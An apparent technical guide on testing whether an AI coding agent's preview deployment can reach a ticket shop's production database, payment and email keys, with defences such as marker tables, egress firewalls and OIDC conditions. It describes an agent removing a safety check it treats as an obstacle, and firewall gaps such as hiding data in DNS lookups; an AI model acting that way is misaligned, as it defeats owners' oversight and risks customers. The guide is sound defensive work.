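A team can test what a preview can reach by deploying one from code it trusts and trying each route to production. Suppose the ticket shop runs on Vercel, and the owner wants an agent to finish the reminder menu. The agent's preview will run as soon as the agent pushes its branch, before anyone has read the code, so the owner should test first. The owner writes a small test page on a new branch, `preview-check`, and pushes it. This preview gets the general Preview settings. The agent's preview will too, unless someone has entered separate values for its branch.

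### Listing what each setting allows

The owner starts by listing the project's environments and their settings:

```bash
vercel environments list
vercel env list --environment production
vercel env list --environment preview
```

The first command also shows custom environments, such as `staging`, which need their own test. The owner then fills in one row per setting:

| Setting | What its holder can do | Preview value | Production value | Can the team undo it? | Verdict |
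|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `DATABASE_URL` | Read, change and delete orders | Hidden | Hidden | Partly, from a backup | Test |
| `STRIPE_KEY` | Charge customers' saved cards | Hidden | Hidden | Partly, with refunds | Test |
| `EMAIL_KEY` | Email anyone in the shop's name | Hidden | Hidden | No | Test |
| `TICKET_STORE_KEY` | Read, replace and delete tickets | `fs_7q2` | `fs_7q2` | Only if the store keeps old versions | Replace before the agent starts |
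| `CRON_SECRET` | Start the live reminder job | None | Hidden | No | Safe |
| `SHOP_NAME` | Nothing | Ticket Shop | Ticket Shop | Nothing to undo | Safe |

"Hidden" marks a value the team saved as a write-only Secret. Someone saved the file store's key as readable Config, so the owner can at least see that previews have the live key. If there are many settings to test, the owner should start with those with irreversible effects, such as `EMAIL_KEY`.

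The list can be incomplete, because a developer may have written a service's address directly into the code, and Netlify Blobs works without a setting. It can also be misleading, because a preview with its own Neon branch doesn't use the listed database address. The owner should also search the code for web addresses and storage functions, and add a row for each.

### Why names and hidden values prove little

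A setting's name shows only what somebody intended. `test-db` could point to the live database server, and `STRIPE_TEST_KEY` could hold a live key. *Config* (2017) describes how a whole environment can end up with the wrong credentials. A team sets up staging so that testers can use every feature without emailing thousands of people or charging real cards. To make staging behave exactly like production, the team has staging's configuration file load production's. If production's file also contains credentials, staging gets those too.

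A preview could have the live payment key even if the team turns on Vercel's optional policy of separate production secrets. Vercel compares only values saved under the same name, so it wouldn't detect the key if the preview's copy were saved as `OLD_STRIPE_KEY`.

The owner has to run the test inside the preview because a laptop can't read the hidden values. According to Netlify's *Secrets Controller*, only code running on Netlify's systems gets a secret's real value, and code elsewhere gets a masked version. Copes suggests a diagnostic page that avoids printing the secret by showing only whether it is "configured" or "missing". But the page would also show "configured" if the preview had the live database's address. A better test page uses each secret for something harmless and shows the result.

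Everyone involved can also be wrong about what an environment can reach. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic describes evaluations that were supposed to be offline but had internet access, and acknowledges that checking all access paths beforehand would have helped.

### A marker in the production database

The owner adds a small table to the production database:

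```sql
CREATE TABLE environment_marker (name text, word text);
INSERT INTO environment_marker VALUES ('production', 'apple');
```

The test database gets the same table, but with the name `preview`. The test page then runs this query through the shop's own database code, so that it also detects a faulty fallback there:

```sql
SELECT name, word, now() FROM environment_marker;
```

If the page shows `preview`, the preview is using the test database. An error proves nothing, because the database may have no marker or the connection may have failed. If the page shows `production`, the preview is using either the live database or a copy of it. To find out which, the owner changes the word in production and reloads the page:

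```sql
UPDATE environment_marker SET word = 'walnut';
```

A preview that shows `walnut` is reading live data, perhaps through a copy that the platform keeps up to date, while one that still shows `apple` has a separate copy. A cached page could also show `apple`, but the time from `now()` would be old too, so the team can tell the two cases apart.

Rails, a web application framework, uses a similar marker. It saves the environment's name in the database when a developer runs migrations. Before a destructive task, Rails checks whether that name is on a list of protected environments and stops if it is. Some developers disliked the extra table in every database. *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases* suggests comparing the connection's settings with those of the protected environments instead. That would avoid the extra table, but it could miss a live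 server with two addresses.

Copying a database also copies its marker. Hashrocket's *Rails 5 saves environment in the DB* notes that this can cause an error when a developer restores a production database to a development environment, and gives a command that corrects the stored name. The ticket shop could have a script write `preview` into each new copy. But if the script gets the live database's address by mistake, it will label production as a preview, and later checks will let previews use it. Neon partly protects against this because, according to its *Protected branches*, branches created from a protected database branch get new passwords, so a script with only the copy's password can't change the original.

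### Finding out whether a payment key is live

The test page can check the hidden payment key by asking Stripe for the account's balance, which doesn't move any money:

```js
const reply = await fetch("https://api.stripe.com/v1/balance", {
  headers: { Authorization: `Bearer ${process.env.STRIPE_KEY}` },
});
const balance = await reply.json();
return new Response(reply.ok ? `live: ${balance.livemode}` : "unknown");
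```

According to Stripe's *The Balance object*, the balance has the same `livemode` field as Stripe's events, and this field is `false` in test mode. The page shows only this field, not the shop's balance.

An error doesn't mean the key is safe. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* gives the example of a key that can only read data about disputes (charges that customers have challenged). Stripe should refuse a balance request with that key even if it is live. The owner can then try a request that the key allows. The owner can also look for the test page's request in the live key's log, since Stripe's *API keys* describes a request log for each key.

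### A test customer and the production logs

To test email, the owner adds an invented customer to the preview's database, with an address whose inbox the team can read, and then buys a ticket as this customer. If the ticket arrives, the preview can email the public. The owner should also add an unsent reminder for this customer and watch the inbox until after the morning job usually runs, in case the platform runs scheduled jobs in previews.

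The preview's database must not contain any real customers' addresses during this test. If it does, and the preview has a live email key, the job will also send the 40 copied reminders to those customers.

If nothing arrives, the message may be late or in the spam folder, or the code may have failed before sending it. To check that the inbox works, the owner can request a password reset from the live shop for an account with the same address. If only that email arrives, the owner should check whether the email company's test mode recorded the preview's message.

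These tests cover only the services on the owner's list, but production's logs can reveal others. Suppose the test customer is called Quillfeather, a name no real customer has, and the owner uses the preview from 10:00 to 10:10. The owner then searches the logs of the live database, file store and outside services for that name and those ten minutes. The test page can also name its database connection `preview-check`. If that name appears in the live database's list of current connections, the preview has connected to production.

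PostgreSQL doesn't log every query by default, so the owner may need to turn on more detailed logging first. The owner should also make one request from the live shop and check that it appears in the logs. Otherwise, an empty search result may only mean that queries weren't being logged.

The owner's results might look like this:

| What the owner tested | Result | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `DATABASE_URL` | The marker's name is `preview` | Nothing |
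| `STRIPE_KEY` | `livemode` is `false` | Nothing |
| `EMAIL_KEY` | The ticket arrived | Enter a test key, redeploy and test again |
| Production logs | The preview contacted the live seat-map service, whose address is in the code | Make the address a setting and enter a test address for previews |

### Stopping a preview that finds the production marker

The shop can check the marker automatically whenever a preview starts:

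```js
const marker = await db.readMarker(); // "production", "preview" or nothing
if (!inProduction && marker !== "preview") {
  throw new Error("This preview is not using a preview database");
}
```

This stops a preview that finds the production marker or no marker at all. The check has to run before the build's migrations and again when a server function connects, because the build and the functions may use different databases.

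Ruby Toolbox's *rails_db_guard* describes a library that does something similar for Rails. Rails' built-in check covers Rails' own destructive commands but not deletions by the application's code, so the library raises an error as soon as a program from another environment tries to connect to a protected database.

An agent that can edit the check can also remove it. If the owner tells the agent to get the preview working, the agent may treat the check as the problem. The error message may even include instructions for bypassing the check, as the Rails message does. According to RubyDoc.info's *Exception*, it says to run the same command again with a particular environment variable.

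Requiring a person to approve changes to this file doesn't help, because the preview runs before anyone approves the merge. The check can still catch mistakes in the settings. To protect production from an agent that removes the check, the team needs a restriction that the agent's branch can't change.

### Limiting what a preview can contact

An outbound traffic rule for the ticket shop's previews could allow connections only to the test database, Stripe and the program that captures email. A preview then couldn't connect to the live database even with the right password. But Stripe uses the same web address for live and test requests, so the rule wouldn't stop a preview from using a live payment key.

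Vercel offers such rules, but not for ordinary previews. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* covers Vercel Sandbox, which provides isolated machines for running code, including code written by agents. By default, a sandbox can contact the whole internet. The owner can block all outgoing traffic or allow only certain domains:

```json
{
  "allow": {
    "test-db.ticketshop.example": [],
    "api.stripe.com": [
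      { "transform": [{ "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer sk_test_..." } }] }
    ]
  }
}
```

The Stripe rule adds the test key after a request leaves the sandbox, so the agent's code never has the key. If the code finds a live key and sends it in the same header, the rule should replace it with the test key. Vercel can't do this for PostgreSQL connections, so the sandbox still needs the test database's password.

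According to Vercel's *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan*, the full firewall is now available on the free plan, and the owner can change its rules while the sandbox is running. The owner could therefore let an agent download the libraries it needs, then cut off its internet access before it starts working with customer data.

The firewall has gaps. For most encrypted traffic, it checks only the domain that a program names when it opens a connection. The program can name an allowed domain and then request a different site on the same servers, unless the servers reject the mismatch. Allowing a range of IP addresses without any domains leaves another gap, because Vercel then lets the program look up any domain name. The program can send data out by hiding it in those lookups.

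Some container-based platforms also let teams filter outgoing traffic. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced allow and deny lists for its Sandboxes and Containers. Each running copy can have its own rules, so a team that runs its previews in these containers could give each preview a different list. Adobe's *Firewall property* describes rules that filter outgoing traffic by domain, IP address or port. These rules are in a configuration file, so a team should check whether an agent can change them on its branch.

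On Netlify, a team can set different firewall rules for its published site and its previews, according to Netlify's *Traffic rules*. However, the rules appear to control who can visit the site, not what its server functions can connect to.

### Making production refuse previews

The owner can also limit access to production itself, for example by having the live database accept connections only from the live shop's network. This protects the database even if the preview has the wrong settings and can contact any address.

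Server functions on Vercel normally use changing IP addresses. A Pro team can get fixed ones for $100 a month per project, plus data charges. Vercel's *Static IPs* warns that these apply to every environment in the project and that a team can't limit them to production. If the live database accepts these addresses, it also accepts connections from previews. A small group of other Vercel customers shares the addresses too, so the database still needs a password. Restricting the database to fixed addresses helps against an agent on the owner's laptop, which connects from a different address.

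Vercel's *Secure Compute* describes a more expensive option for Enterprise teams. Each environment can have its own private network with its own fixed addresses, so the live database can accept connections only from production's addresses. This doesn't cover middleware (code that runs before a request reaches the rest of the application) or functions that use Vercel's Edge Runtime.

On Netlify, fixed outgoing addresses are an add-on to Enterprise plans. Netlify's *Private Connectivity for builds and functions* doesn't mention a way to give previews different addresses from production. The team could create a second site for previews and leave fixed addresses off for its functions, but builds for all the team's sites use the same fixed addresses. If the live database accepts those addresses, a preview's build could still run a migration on it.

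Database and payment companies offer their own access restrictions. According to Neon's *IP Allow*, a team can limit connections to protected database branches, such as production, and leave the previews' branches open. Stripe lets a team attach an access policy to each key, based on IP addresses, countries or whole networks. If a preview uses a live key from a place the policy doesn't allow, Stripe blocks the request and notifies the team, so the team learns that the preview has the key. The policy has to be narrow enough to exclude previews, because one that allows all of Amazon's network will also allow a preview running there.

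A service can also check a program's identity instead of its address. The OIDC token that Vercel gives each deployment names the team, project and environment, and a team can exchange it for temporary access to AWS, Google Cloud or Azure. For AWS, the ticket shop could use this condition:

```json
"StringEquals": {
  "oidc.vercel.com/acme:aud": "https://vercel.com/acme",
  "oidc.vercel.com/acme:sub": "owner:acme:project:ticketshop:environment:production"
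}
```

A preview's token ends in `environment:preview`, so AWS rejects it. The agent's code can't change this, because Vercel signs the token. According to Vercel's *OIDC Federation Reference*, OIDC federation is available on all plans, and function tokens for previews and production expire after two hours.

The owner has to name the environment in the condition. One of Vercel's examples is a looser policy that accepts previews and production from any of the team's projects. AWS requires only the `aud` condition for Vercel's shared token service. By default, `aud` identifies the team, so it is the same for previews and production.

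The table compares these restrictions for a preview and a laptop that have copies of all the live shop's settings:

| What protects the live database | Can the preview connect? | Can the laptop connect? |
|---|---|---|
| A password | Yes | Yes |
| A password and Vercel's Static IPs | Yes | No |
| A password and a Secure Compute network used only by production | No | No |
| An OIDC condition that names production | No | No |

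For a small shop whose database is on AWS, the OIDC condition is the best choice because it separates previews from production without an Enterprise plan. It works only if the database doesn't also accept an ordinary password that the preview might have. It doesn't protect payments, since Stripe's keys work independently of OIDC.

The owner should test the restriction by trying to break it. For a password-protected database, the owner can create a login that can read only the marker table, give it to `preview-check`, and try to connect to production. If the connection succeeds, the restriction has failed, but the preview can't read or change any orders.

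### Why one review is not enough

Suppose a project has 30 settings, and each independently has a 2% chance of the wrong scope. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The chance that at least one setting is wrong is:

```text
1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%
```

With only ten settings, the chance would be about 18%, so removing settings that previews don't need substantially lowers the risk. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because someone who pastes in a whole file for the wrong environment may get all 30 settings wrong at once.

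Even a perfect review becomes out of date as the team changes its settings. If the team makes three changes a month, and each has a 2% chance of introducing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake within a year is about 52%.

We found no published measurement of how often previews have production credentials. According to a message accompanying the change that added the Rails marker, Heroku received "a non-trivial number" of requests to restore databases after people accidentally ran tests on production. The message calls this an anecdote and doesn't say whether any of the cases involved previews. In a Vercel lesson, production and every preview start with the same webhook secret, but that is a teaching example.

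The owner should repeat the tests after any of these events:

| Event | What may have changed |
|---|---|
| Someone adds or replaces a setting | The new value may also go to previews |
| The team connects a new service | The integration may add settings automatically |
| Someone creates a custom environment or a value for one branch | The original test didn't cover it |
| An agent edits the build command or a file such as `netlify.toml` | The branch's preview may use different values |
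| The platform changes how it works | Scheduled jobs may start running in previews, for example |

The team should also test on a schedule, since people forget to report changes. A nightly job can push a new branch with the test page, open the preview and alert the owner if the marker or `livemode` has the wrong value. The owner should keep the job and the original test page in a separate repository that the agent can't change.

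After correcting a setting, the owner should also replace the production password or key, because earlier previews still have the old one. The owner should then open the test page at both its new and old commit addresses to confirm that neither preview can reach production.
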